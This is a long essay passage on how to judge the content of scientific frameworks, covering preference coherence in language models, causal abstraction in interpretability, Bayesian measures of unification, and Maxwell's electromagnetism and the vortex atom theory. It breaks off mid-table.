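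Agents with preference gaps are vulnerable to a money pump. The agent can take the egg plus a dollar now, or move on and choose between the egg alone and the album. It has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so it might move on and then pick the egg, ending up with a dollar less than it could have had. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After passing up the egg plus a dollar, it would then take the album. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can predict its own later choices. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money pumps for the other three axioms, but Thornley points out that they all assume completeness.

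Some defenders reply that they never meant "coherence theorem" so strictly. They use the term for any result showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of loss is consistent in a certain way. Such results exist, but calling them coherence theorems does not supply the missing argument for completeness.

A better reply is that an agent with incomplete preferences can miss gains. *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and grants that this agent isn't necessarily following a dominated strategy. The agent resembles a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose a committee of two will receive one of two equally likely offers. The first is worth +3 to one member and −1 to the other, and the second is the reverse. Whichever offer arrives, the member who would lose from it vetoes it. If the members agree beforehand to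 accept either offer, each expects to gain 1, and the committee then acts as if it ranked those options. Defenders of incomplete preferences answer that a suitably far-sighted agent cannot predictably do better by its own standards. Either way, Thornley's narrower point holds, since an agent can avoid sure losses without having complete preferences. Whether opportunities for gain push an agent toward complete preferences depends on the offers it receives and the commitments it can make.

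### Measuring coherence in language models

Large language models make good test subjects, because researchers can ask them for thousands of choices over a fixed list of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and required the answer "A" or "B". They asked in both orders, combined the answers and fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ²:

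P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed cycles. Coin flips would produce cycles in a quarter of them, so the fit isn't trivial. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which tested axioms individually, also found high transitivity, with scores from 0.957 to 1. But the models violated the requirement that adding a third option should not change the relative appeal of the first two.

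Critics have mostly questioned what the setup adds to the results. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared the same countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. The scoring differed from the original, and the forced answers may still reflect a real tendency, but the completeness here came from the question format. Adding one life to one side would help show whether "No preference" means indifference or a gap in the model's preferences.

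Averaging can also create structure. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, covering seven principles in 12 sets of questions per model. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the more probable choice on every pair. Random choices would fit a ranking in about one set in 400, so the choices have real structure. But the model followed its ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When each model's 12 sets were averaged, the results for four of the five models fitted a single ranking, but for three of those four, that ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made their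 choices less stable.

A defender can also attribute any cycle to noise, so it matters what kind of noise the statistical model allows. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the assumption of one ranking with the same kind of noise for every item. Under that assumption, a language model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as reliably as either. Seven open models broke this rule too often to fit the assumption in nearly all cases, even when comparing city populations, so the inconsistency isn't specific to values. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, which permits some of these violations. But their statistical model cannot produce a cycle of majority choices, and Chawla and colleagues found one in GPT-OSS 20B. When choosing whom a runaway car should sacrifice,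 it picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several consistent rankings, and such mixtures often predicted its choices better than a single ranking did. A mixture can fit more patterns of choice than one ranking can, but not every pattern. In a cycle where A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, any ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices, so under a mixture their probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture of rankings could produce their models' choices, and only 13 of the 60 sets passed. A utility function fits answers about amounts of money even less well. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would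 pay for things. The difference between two items' prices should equal the payment that makes the person indifferent to swapping them, but no single utility function could reproduce the answers faithfully.

The claim that coherence grows with capability has better support, though the support varies by task. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the tasks were answering questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 after excluding models that strongly favoured the first or second position). For occupational tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is a fair way to measure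 how models behave, but a trend that comes from declining position bias is weak evidence that values are emerging.

The claim that these utilities act as goals needs evidence from outside the choice task. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60 percent of open-ended questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested effort instead. Its fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of choices not used in the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that winning would fund an outcome they had ranked high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Urging the models to do well improved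 the work in 25 of the 28. A utility function can therefore summarise forced choices very well without predicting what a model will work for.

### When an algorithm describes a network

Causal abstraction has a similar weakness, although it describes the inside of a system. Interpretability researchers can often guess an algorithm that would produce a network's answers, but many algorithms give the same answers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains that causal abstraction defines when a causal model faithfully simplifies the network's own causal structure. Researchers test this by changing the network's internal state and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

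In a small example from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, the input has four items, and the task is to say whether "Are the first two items equal?" and "Are the last two items equal?" have the same answer. The high-level model is an algorithm that stores each answer in its own variable and then compares the two. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, called the base, but replaces one variable with the value that variable takes on a second input, called the source.

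| Run | First two equal? | Last two equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: red, red, blue, green | Yes | No | Different |
| Source: red, blue, green, green | No | Yes | Different |
| Base, with the first answer from the source | No | No | Same |

The researchers then make the corresponding swap in the network. They run the network on the source, record the internal activity that supposedly holds the first answer, and paste that activity into a run on the base. If the network uses this algorithm, its output should change to "same", even though it gives "different" for both original inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. Guessing would score about 50 percent if the two outputs were equally common.

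The first answer may be spread over many neurons, so researchers need an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. They swap those coordinates and convert the result back into ordinary activity. In distributed alignment search, they train the map so that the swaps have the predicted effects. This is efficient, but it means they optimise the map for the same agreement they later count as evidence.

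### Matching any network to any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the alignment map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activity.
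3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable in the algorithm its own place.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps that use values from real inputs, as most experiments do. The second assumption means that a sufficiently complicated map can identify exactly which inputs went into a swap. The third means that the map can always give activity that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map therefore works like a lookup table that stores the right response for every swap. Shah's utility function likewise contains a record of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

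Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

They also trained maps on real networks, because a proof that such a map exists does not show that anyone can find it. For the equality task, they compared three kinds of map on a small three-layer network.

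| Alignment map | What it assumes about the network | Result for the algorithm above |
|---|---|---|
| None, using neurons as they are | Each variable has its own neurons | Generally the lowest accuracy |
| Linear | Each variable has its own directions in the layer's activity | Much lower accuracy in the third layer than before it |
| Non-linear | Variables may have any reversible encoding | Near-perfect accuracy in every layer |

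With a linear map, the variables appear to become hard to find in the third layer, but this pattern disappears with the non-linear map. The most complicated maps also scored over 80 percent on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. After a text in which Kristi and Juana find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the name using a variable for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. They also worked, although less accurately, on trained models that were too small to learn the task. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every training step of the largest model, which began to learn the task only around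 step 3,000. These networks did not meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs outside the conditions the theorem covers. Older interpretability tools had a similar problem. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that classifiers trained to read information out of networks often seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones.

The maps sometimes failed. In the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map for a different algorithm that copies the first item before computing the answer. Sutter and colleagues found signs that their map was not powerful enough. In the language task, accuracy fell sharply when the test used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable.

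That failure suggests that the most useful remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input, not just new examples of the same kind. Another is to report how accuracy rises with the map's complexity. Researchers who trained classifiers on network activity had the same debate, and tried measuring how much a classifier could memorise or how much information was needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues say they never agreed on a solution.

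The third remedy is to allow only linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant information linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose along with the model's own performance, so its accuracy could be used to distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. But the map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that it may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the result as support for linear encoding but say they cannot formally justify this. They also cite studies that found non-linear encoding of some concepts.

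### Finding the restriction that does the work

The practical rule is to find the restriction that gives a framework its content and seek evidence for it from outside the fit. Removing that restriction lets the framework fit a system it had excluded, as happens with the fruit trader and the untrained network. The restriction may therefore explain most of a successful fit, as the added assumptions may for the free energy principle.

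| | Expected utility | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| System to exclude | A trader with cyclic preferences | A network with random weights |
| What lets it in | Utility over whole histories | An alignment map of any complexity |
| Restriction that keeps it out | One utility for each outcome, fixed in advance | A simple map, such as a linear one |
| Independent evidence to look for | The same ranking when the order or wording changes, and behaviour outside the choice task that follows it | Success on new kinds of input, and signs of linear encoding from other methods |

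A funder considering work on either framework can ask for the result on the excluded system before looking at the main result. For causal abstraction, that means training the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, on a randomly initialised copy of the network. For preferences, it means fitting the utilities to questions in one order and predicting the answers in the other. Both controls take little effort compared with the original experiments. If an untrained network scores 95 percent, a trained network's score of 97 percent is very weak evidence that it uses the algorithm.

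## Measure how much the framework unifies

The third check is to measure how far a framework lets people predict one finding from another. A framework can pass the previous check by excluding some systems, even if its findings share only a vocabulary. Economists and ecologists could agree to call both bread prices and rabbit populations "state variables", but that wouldn't help anyone predict one from the other. Fisher's formulas, by contrast, let people calculate the correlation between siblings from the correlations between spouses and between parents and children.

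### A measure in bits

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), takes up Friedman's idea that science reduces the number of independent facts. But instead of counting facts, he measures how much they depend on one another. A hypothesis unifies two findings if, supposing it is true, learning one of them tells us more about the other than it otherwise would. For findings e₁ and e₂, the mutual information is:

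I(e₁, e₂) = log₂ [ P(e₁ and e₂) / ( P(e₁) × P(e₂) ) ]

It is zero if the findings are independent and positive if each makes the other more probable. The degree of unification, U, is the mutual information calculated on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, minus the mutual information without that assumption. It then follows from Bayes' theorem that:

support from both findings = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + U

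Support here means the logarithm of the factor by which evidence multiplies the hypothesis's probability. Unification is therefore part of the evidence, and counting it doesn't require assuming that nature is simple.

Suppose two findings each have a probability of 0.1 under a hypothesis and also under its only rival. Under the rival, they are independent, so the probability of both is 0.01 and their mutual information is zero. Under the hypothesis, the second finding is certain given the first, so the probability of both is 0.1 and their mutual information is log₂(0.1 / 0.01), or 3.32 bits. Neither finding favours the hypothesis by itself, but together they favour it by a factor of ten. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 50 percent chance beforehand should now give it about 91 percent, and someone who gave it 1 percent should now give it about 9 percent.

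The 3.32 bits are the gain over the rival. U is smaller for the person who started at 50 percent, because that person already half expected the findings to go together. Without assuming either hypothesis, the probability of both findings was 0.055 and their mutual information was 2.46 bits. Subtracting this from 3.32 gives a U of 0.86 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of 91 percent to 50 percent.

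A list of findings does not unify them on this measure. If a hypothesis is only the claim that both findings occur, each is certain given the hypothesis, so learning one gives us no further information about the other. The same is true of a theory with every parameter fixed. To see what a framework unifies, we have to start with its parameters open, set them using one finding and see what follows for the other. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell used the term consilience for cases where scientists adjusted a hypothesis to one class of facts and it then fitted a different class. He thought this agreement, "unforeseen and uncontemplated", was the best evidence for a hypothesis.

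Someone weighing a framework can ask its supporters to name two findings and estimate the probability of the second given the first, with and without the framework. If the framework raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the gain is 3 bits. If the probability doesn't change, the framework has only renamed the findings.

### Why Mars goes backwards

Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but sometimes it stops and moves backwards for a while. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, Mars travels on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels along a larger circle around the Earth. Mars seems to go backwards when its motion on the small circle is opposite to the centre's motion and faster. In Copernicus's system, the planets, including the Earth, orbit the Sun, and Mars seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it.

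Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the sky and moves backwards once every 2.14 years. In Copernicus's system, either figure can be calculated from the other. In a year the Earth completes one orbit and Mars completes 1/1.88, or 0.532, of an orbit. The Earth gains 0.468 of a lap each year, so it overtakes Mars every 1/0.468 = 2.14 years. In the basic Ptolemaic system, the speed on the epicycle can take any value, so the 2.14 years can't be calculated from the 1.88. If an astronomer who knew neither figure would have given the second a probability of 1 in 50, the Copernican link between them provides log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits of unification. The other planets add more.

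Counting parts misses this advantage. Kuhn pointed out that the full Ptolemaic and Copernican systems each used more than thirty circles and were about equally accurate, and he concluded that the first astronomers to choose between them could choose only by taste. Myrvold considers this conclusion premature, because the number of circles doesn't show whether one motion constrains another.

Ptolemy's system links the two figures just as tightly, because he added a rule that the line from the centre of Mars's epicycle to Mars always stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun. But nothing else in the system gives a reason to expect this rule, so the system must start out less probable with it than without it. The extra support from this link only makes up for that lower starting probability. Ptolemy could still reasonably prefer his system, because he believed a moving Earth would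 leave the clouds behind.

Tycho Brahe's system has the same link without a moving Earth. Its planets circle the Sun, and the Sun circles the Earth. Retrograde motion is therefore good evidence that the planets' orbits centre on the Sun, but it doesn't help decide between Copernicus and Tycho. As with the free energy principle, a successful prediction supports only the assumption that produces it.

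### Newton's two routes to the inverse-square law

Newton inferred the law of gravity from two kinds of observation. The first was Kepler's finding that, across different planets, the period T grows as the 3/2 power of the distance r from the Sun. A body moving in a circle has an acceleration proportional to r/T², so the planets' accelerations are proportional to r/r³, or 1/r².

The other observation concerns one planet at a time. A planet's aphelion, the point of its orbit farthest from the Sun, stays almost still from one orbit to the next. Newton showed that if the force varies as r to the power λ and the orbit is nearly circular, the aphelion moves in each revolution by:

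p = 360° × ( 1/√(λ + 3) − 1 )

This is zero only when λ is −2. Even a small change in the exponent would have been easy to see:

| Force varies as | Aphelion moves in each orbit | Period varies as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / r^1.9 | 16.8° backwards | r^1.45 |
| 1 / r² | Not at all | r^1.5 |
| 1 / r^2.1 | 19.5° forwards | r^1.55 |

If a single power law governs all the planets, we can use the aphelion of one planet to work out how the periods of the others depend on distance. Without that assumption, the two facts have no obvious connection. Similarly, Maxwell's link between electricity and light made it possible to calculate the speed of light from electrical measurements.

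A more general hypothesis would have unified less. If each planet had its own force law, we could infer little about Jupiter's period from Mars's aphelion. Myrvold adds that even under a single force law, the facts are independent if the law could be any function of distance, all equally likely. A framework that allows every function would describe both of Newton's facts without connecting them. The range of phenomena a framework can describe, which researchers often advertise, therefore doesn't show how much it unifies.

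### Fewer parameters and better predictions

Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, use a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to explain why unification is valuable. A model with many adjustable parameters can overfit, matching the random errors in the data as well as the real pattern. A unified model usually has fewer parameters and so overfits less.

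*Simplicity in Model Selection* (Norton, 2012) illustrates this with an example in which 100 tosses of a fair coin give 42 heads. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the data, is −68.0 for a model tuned to 42 percent heads and −69.3 for a model that assumes a fair coin. A higher value means a better fit, so the tuned model seems better. But if the next 100 tosses give 55 heads, the tuned model's log-likelihood falls to −72.2, while the fair-coin model's stays at −69.3.

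Akaike showed that under certain conditions, overfitting inflates the log-likelihood by about one for each parameter. His criterion corrects for this, and the model with the lowest score should predict new data best:

score = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

Suppose two laboratories study different systems, and someone proposes one model for both.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Score |
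|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 3 | −52 | 110 |
| Two separate models | 6 | −50 | 112 |
| Two separate models, with three parameters "fixed" at their fitted values | 3 | −50 | 106 |

The shared model fits slightly worse than the separate models in the second row, but it should predict better. A slightly worse fit can be worth accepting if the framework predicts better.

The last row shows how easily people can cheat. Norton points out that anyone can take a model's best-fitting values, declare some of them constants and report fewer parameters. The formula doesn't correct for this. A fair comparison has to count every number tuned to the data, including those that a framework's supporters now describe as part of its basic structure.

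Norton also objects to how far Forster and Sober extend the argument. Akaike's derivation assumes a large data set and a true answer that lies within the model. It deals with random noise, which the contrast between Copernicus and Ptolemy doesn't depend on. Norton considers the formula a correction that holds when its assumptions do, not a general preference for simplicity.

The two accounts also differ on what happens as data accumulate. If the shared model's worse fit reflects a small but real difference between the two systems, ten times as much data would give log-likelihoods of roughly −520 for the shared model and −500 for the separate models. Their Akaike scores would be 1,046 and 1,012, and the separate models would win because lower is better. Akaike's penalty does not grow with the data, so it matters less and less. But better measurements of Mars did not weaken the link between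 its two periods. Myrvold therefore holds that the support a theory gains from unification goes well beyond its resistance to overfitting. Forster, in *Discussion*, grants that Myrvold has identified an important feature of unified theories but still thinks predictive accuracy explains its value better.

Akaike's criterion suits noisy data and models with a clear number of parameters, while Myrvold's measure suits frameworks meant to establish a definite link between findings. For either measure, a good test is to fit the framework in one domain and use it to predict results in another.

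### Can a coincidence unify?

The philosopher Marc Lange objected in 2004 that Myrvold's measure is too easy to satisfy. According to *Unification and Surprise* (Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, 2025), he argued that two unrelated theories would count as unified if someone simply joined them together. Lange also compared Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in quanta with the hypothesis that light only coincidentally behaves as if it did. Both create the same links between phenomena, but only Einstein's explains those links.

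In *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, Myrvold (2016) replies with a coin example. Two reports each list ten tosses as HHHTTHTHHT. Suppose that, before anyone saw the reports, they were equally likely to have come from one coin or two.

| Hypothesis | Relative probability before | Effect of the match | Relative probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fair coin, reported twice | 1 | × 1,024 | 1,024 |
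| Two fair coins | 1 | × 1 | 1 |
| Two fair coins that happened to give the same results | 1/1,024 | × 1,024 | 1 |

The match supports the coincidence hypothesis as much as it supports the one-coin hypothesis. But the coincidence hypothesis began 1,024 times less probable than the plain two-coin hypothesis, so the match only makes it as probable as that hypothesis. This answers the objection as long as people remember the low initial probability. It is easy to forget when someone has added the extra claim after seeing the data, because by then the claim looks like an ordinary part of the theory.

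Lange also objects that the measure sometimes gives no credit to a common explanation that seems to deserve it. Suppose a patient has pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs, and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus can cause both. Alternatively, flu may have caused the pleuritis, and Bloom's syndrome, an unrelated condition, may have caused the rash. Once we assume that the patient has lupus, learning that they have one symptom doesn't change the probability of the other, so U doesn't favour lupus over the two separate diseases.

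Blanchard's *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (2018) attributes the advantage to prior probabilities instead. Suppose each of the three diseases affects one person in a thousand, and lupus predicts each symptom as well as its rival does. The chance of having both flu and Bloom's syndrome is then one in a million, so lupus is a thousand times more probable than that combination. Blanchard describes this as mutual information between the explanations rather than between the findings. Because lupus explains both symptoms, the explanation of one fully determines the explanation of the other.

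However, this advantage depends on how common each disease is. If flu affected one person in ten and the other condition one in fifty, one patient in five hundred would have both, and the two-disease explanation would be twice as probable as lupus. Myrvold therefore rejects any general rule that common explanations deserve higher priors. Blanchard likewise concedes that his account gives explanations no bonus over brute coincidences, which usually fare worse because they are improbable in themselves. A framework's advantage similarly depends on whether its single mechanism is about as plausible as each of the separate mechanisms it would replace, and a principle meant to cover perception, action and life itself is usually less plausible.

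Myrvold accepts that offering a common explanation can make a theory more worth developing, because the theory would improve our understanding if it turned out to be true. But he warns against treating this as evidence that the theory is true.

### When surprise counts as evidence

Castellani and colleagues argue that Myrvold's measure leaves out another kind of evidence, the discovery that a unified theory is possible at all. Their argument applies under three conditions:

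1. Scientists have data from two or more distinct domains.
2. Because the data are so different and complex, they don't expect any unified theory to cover them.
3. They find one.

The scientists can infer from the discovery that the correct theory is probably unified, since this would explain why the data allow a unified theory. "Correct" here means agreeing with all the data anyone could collect in those domains. The scientists can also infer that the particular theory they found is probably the correct one, but only if there are few other unified theories.

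Let u be the prior probability that the correct theory is unified. Let s be the chance that some unified theory would fit the existing data even if the correct theory were not unified. After the discovery, the probability that the correct theory is unified is:

u / [ u + (1 − u) × s ]

Their toy calculation has one unified candidate and nine non-unified ones. The unified candidate is twice as probable as each of the others, so u is 2/11, or 0.18. If a unified theory was bound to exist, s is 1 and the probability stays at 0.18. If s is 0.1, it rises to 0.69. A small allowance for a second unified theory lowers the probability of the one the scientists found to 0.66.

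The result depends on s, which physicists can estimate in one case. Grand unified theories treat three of the fundamental forces as parts of a single larger symmetry. The known particles fit such a symmetry, but only about 3 percent of the possible collections of particles would. Someone who gave grand unification a 3 percent chance before considering this fit should raise that to 49 percent. The fit gives less support to any one version of the theory, because the particles fit several symmetries.

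Surprise that comes from ignorance doesn't count. People who believe conspiracy theories are often impressed by how many events one plot can explain, but such theories are so flexible that somebody can nearly always construct one, which puts s close to 1. Castellani and colleagues see a milder case in theories of how the Indo-European languages spread. One popular theory credited farming from Anatolia, and another credited horse riding from the Eurasian steppe. The evidence constrained the theories so little that a careful scholar could construct either one, and recent genetic work has made both more doubtful.

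In a young field, s is usually unknown because researchers have barely explored the possible theories. Someone impressed by a new framework's reach may therefore not know how easy such frameworks are to build. If u is 0.18, the formula gives a probability after the discovery of 0.69 when s is 0.1, 0.31 when s is 0.5, and 0.20 when s is 0.9.

Researchers can estimate s by giving the framework's developers pairs of findings that nobody thinks are related, or real findings mixed with invented ones, and seeing how often they produce an equally convincing unification. Failed attempts to unify the same findings with other tools are also informative if capable people tried hard. So is a search for rival unified theories. If nobody has yet looked for a rival, the lack of one is only weak evidence that this theory is correct.

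## Check which facts were established first: electromagnetism, vortex atoms and heat engines

A framework that connects unreliable findings is no more reliable than the findings. The fourth check is to list what researchers had measured before anyone proposed the framework, and see which of those results follow from its equations. Two Victorian frameworks make a good comparison because overlapping groups of British physicists built both on the mathematics of whirling fluids, as *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era* (2019) describes. James Clerk Maxwell used vortices to picture electric and magnetic fields, and physicists still use his theory. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are vortices, an idea physicists gave up within about thirty years.

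### The laws Maxwell inherited

By the time Maxwell began, others had worked out most of the laws his theory would cover. *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’* (Longair, 2015) goes through them in order.

| Date | Researcher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1770s–1780s | Coulomb | Electric and magnetic forces weaken with the square of the distance |
| 1820 | Ørsted | An electric current has a magnetic field around it |
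| 1820s | Biot, Savart and Ampère | How the strength of that field depends on the current and the distance |
| 1827 | Ohm | The current through a material is proportional to the voltage |
| 1831 | Faraday | A changing magnetic field produces a current |
| 1834 | Lenz | That current opposes the change |
| 1845 | Neumann | Faraday's law as an equation |

These laws didn't depend on Maxwell's view of electricity. Wilhelm Weber in Germany had already unified them in a rival theory, in which charges act on one another directly across empty space. Ohm's law was the least secure of them, and it remained controversial until Maxwell and a student confirmed it precisely in 1876. Maxwell included it among his equations, but physicists no longer count it as one of Maxwell's equations.

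In 1856 Maxwell wrote several of the laws of electromagnetism as equations by comparing magnetic lines of force to the flow of a fluid. He still had no physical picture of what might produce them.

### Vortices, idle wheels and the speed of light

Kelvin had argued that magnetism involves rotation, because a magnetic field can rotate the plane in which light vibrates. Maxwell developed this idea in a series of papers in 1861 and 1862. He imagined space full of vortex tubes lying along the magnetic lines of force, spinning faster where the field is stronger. Neighbouring vortices that turn the same way would rub against each other, so he put small "idle wheels" between them, as an engineer might. The wheels were particles of electricity. They could travel through a conductor, which made a current. In an insulator or empty space, an electric field could only push them slightly out of place,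 against an elastic resistance.

Maxwell believed that space contains a mechanical medium of some kind, but he did not think it really contained wheels. He called the arrangement of wheels "somewhat awkward" and said he was proposing it only as a conceivable mechanism.

The elastic displacement gave him something new. When an electric field changes, the particles shift, and Maxwell counted this small movement as a current even where no charge flows through. He added it to Ampère's law. In modern notation, for a wave that travels along x through empty space, with electric field E and magnetic field B, the laws are:

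- Faraday's law: ∂E/∂x = −∂B/∂t
- Ampère's law with Maxwell's addition: ∂B/∂x = −ε₀μ₀ ∂E/∂t

The constants ε₀ and μ₀ set the strength of electric and magnetic forces. If the wave keeps its shape and moves at speed c, Faraday's law gives E = cB and the extended Ampère's law gives B = ε₀μ₀cE. Both can be true only if:

c = 1/√(ε₀μ₀)

Without Maxwell's addition, the right-hand side of Ampère's law would be zero and there would be no wave.

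Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had already measured the quantity Maxwell needed to calculate this speed. They compared the electrostatic and magnetic effects of the same charge in an experiment that did not involve light.

| Measurement | Metres per second |
|---|---|
| Weber and Kohlrausch, from electrical experiments | 310,740,000 |
| Fizeau, speed of light | 314,858,000 |
| Foucault, speed of light | 298,000,000 |
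| Modern value for light | 299,792,458 |

Maxwell first compared the electrical figure with Fizeau's measurement of the speed of light, which was 1.3 percent higher. He wrote that he could "scarcely avoid the inference" that light consists of waves in the medium that causes electricity and magnetism. The match was partly luck, since both figures were too high. In 1865 he used Foucault's better measurement, and the gap grew to 4.3 percent. That was still close for two quantities that nobody had much reason to expect to be equal.

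### Keeping the equations and dropping the mechanism

In 1865 Maxwell published the theory again without the vortices and wheels, as 20 equations in 20 variables. He still assumed that some kind of matter moved in the space around magnets and charges, but he no longer described its parts. He also tried to treat gravity the same way, but stopped because, he said, he couldn't understand the properties the medium would have needed. Heinrich Hertz detected electromagnetic waves in the late 1880s. According to The Victorian Web, he advised physicists to take the equations as given and change their models to fit.

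Historians disagree about how much the vortices helped. Chalmers (2001), in *Maxwell, Mechanism, and the Nature of Electricity*, argues that Maxwell succeeded in spite of his attempts to reduce electromagnetism to mechanics. Nappo (2021), in *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies*, points out that Maxwell had earlier described analogies as ways of arranging known results, yet he defended his addition to Ampère's law partly by the mechanical properties of the material between the vortices. It seems that the mechanism helped him find the new term but that the term doesn't need it. Ampère's original law fails wherever charge is building up, such as on the plates of a charging capacitor, and Maxwell's addition corrects this whatever space is made of.

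Morrison (2000), in *Maxwell's Unification of Electromagnetism and Optics*, concludes from this history that unification and explanation are separate achievements. Maxwell's equations unified electricity, magnetism and light without a mechanical account of how the medium worked. She also distinguishes describing different phenomena in one theory from showing that they are the same kind of thing. Maxwell's electric and magnetic fields remained two quantities linked by equations. They became aspects of one field only in Einstein's 1905 theory, where the division into electric and magnetic parts depends on the observer's motion.

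Morrison adds that even Maxwell did not present the theory's unifying power as evidence for it, and that physicists on the Continent took about fifteen years after his 1873 treatise to accept the theory. *Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories* (2001) replies that nobody thinks unification is enough for acceptance, and that Maxwell's case leaves open whether it counts in a theory's favour when other things are equal. This reply is convincing, and Maxwell's reaction to the two speeds supports it. He treated a specific numerical link between electricity and light as evidence, and such a link also counts in a theory's favour on Myrvold's measure.

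### Why a vortex looked like an atom

In 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz worked out how vortices behave in a perfect fluid, which has no friction and can't be compressed. Pressure can move a small ball of this fluid, but it can't start or stop the ball spinning, because the pressure on its surface always points towards its centre. Fluid that is rotating therefore keeps rotating, and fluid that isn't rotating never starts.

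Helmholtz defined the strength of a thin vortex tube as its cross-section multiplied by its speed of rotation. He proved that this strength is the same all along the tube and never changes. If the tube stretches until its cross-section halves, it spins twice as fast. It can't taper to nothing inside the fluid, because it would have to spin infinitely fast there, so it must either end at a wall or close into a loop. Kelvin later expressed the result with a quantity called the circulation, the fluid's velocity u added up around a closed loop that moves with the fluid:

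Γ = ∮ u · dl, which stays constant over time

Kelvin read Helmholtz's paper years before he connected it with atoms. His friend Peter Guthrie Tait changed his mind in January 1867 with a demonstration of smoke rings, made using a pair of boxes. Rings that met at an angle bounced apart without touching, and nobody could cut one with a knife because it moved out of the way (Silliman, 1963, *William Thomson*). A month later, Kelvin proposed that every atom is a vortex in a perfect fluid that fills all space.

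The alternatives to vortex atoms looked worse. One was the ancient idea of hard, elastic atoms, which Kelvin said explained the properties of matter only by giving those properties to the atom. The other came from the eighteenth-century priest Roger Boscovich, who described atoms as points that attract and repel each other. His followers could choose whatever law of force they needed. Maxwell wrote in 1875 that the greatest merit of vortex atoms was that they left no such freedom. Once a vortex was moving, the laws of fluid motion determined everything else about it.

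### What the theory could not calculate

van der Laan (2012), in *The Vortex Theory of Atoms*, describes a core group of three, Kelvin, William Hicks and J. J. Thomson (no relation to Kelvin), with about a dozen others around them. By 1888 physicists had published over a hundred papers on the topic. Kragh (2002), in *The Vortex Atom*, dates the theory's life from 1867 to about 1898. Its supporters tried to explain much of physics and chemistry with it.

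| Phenomenon | Proposed explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
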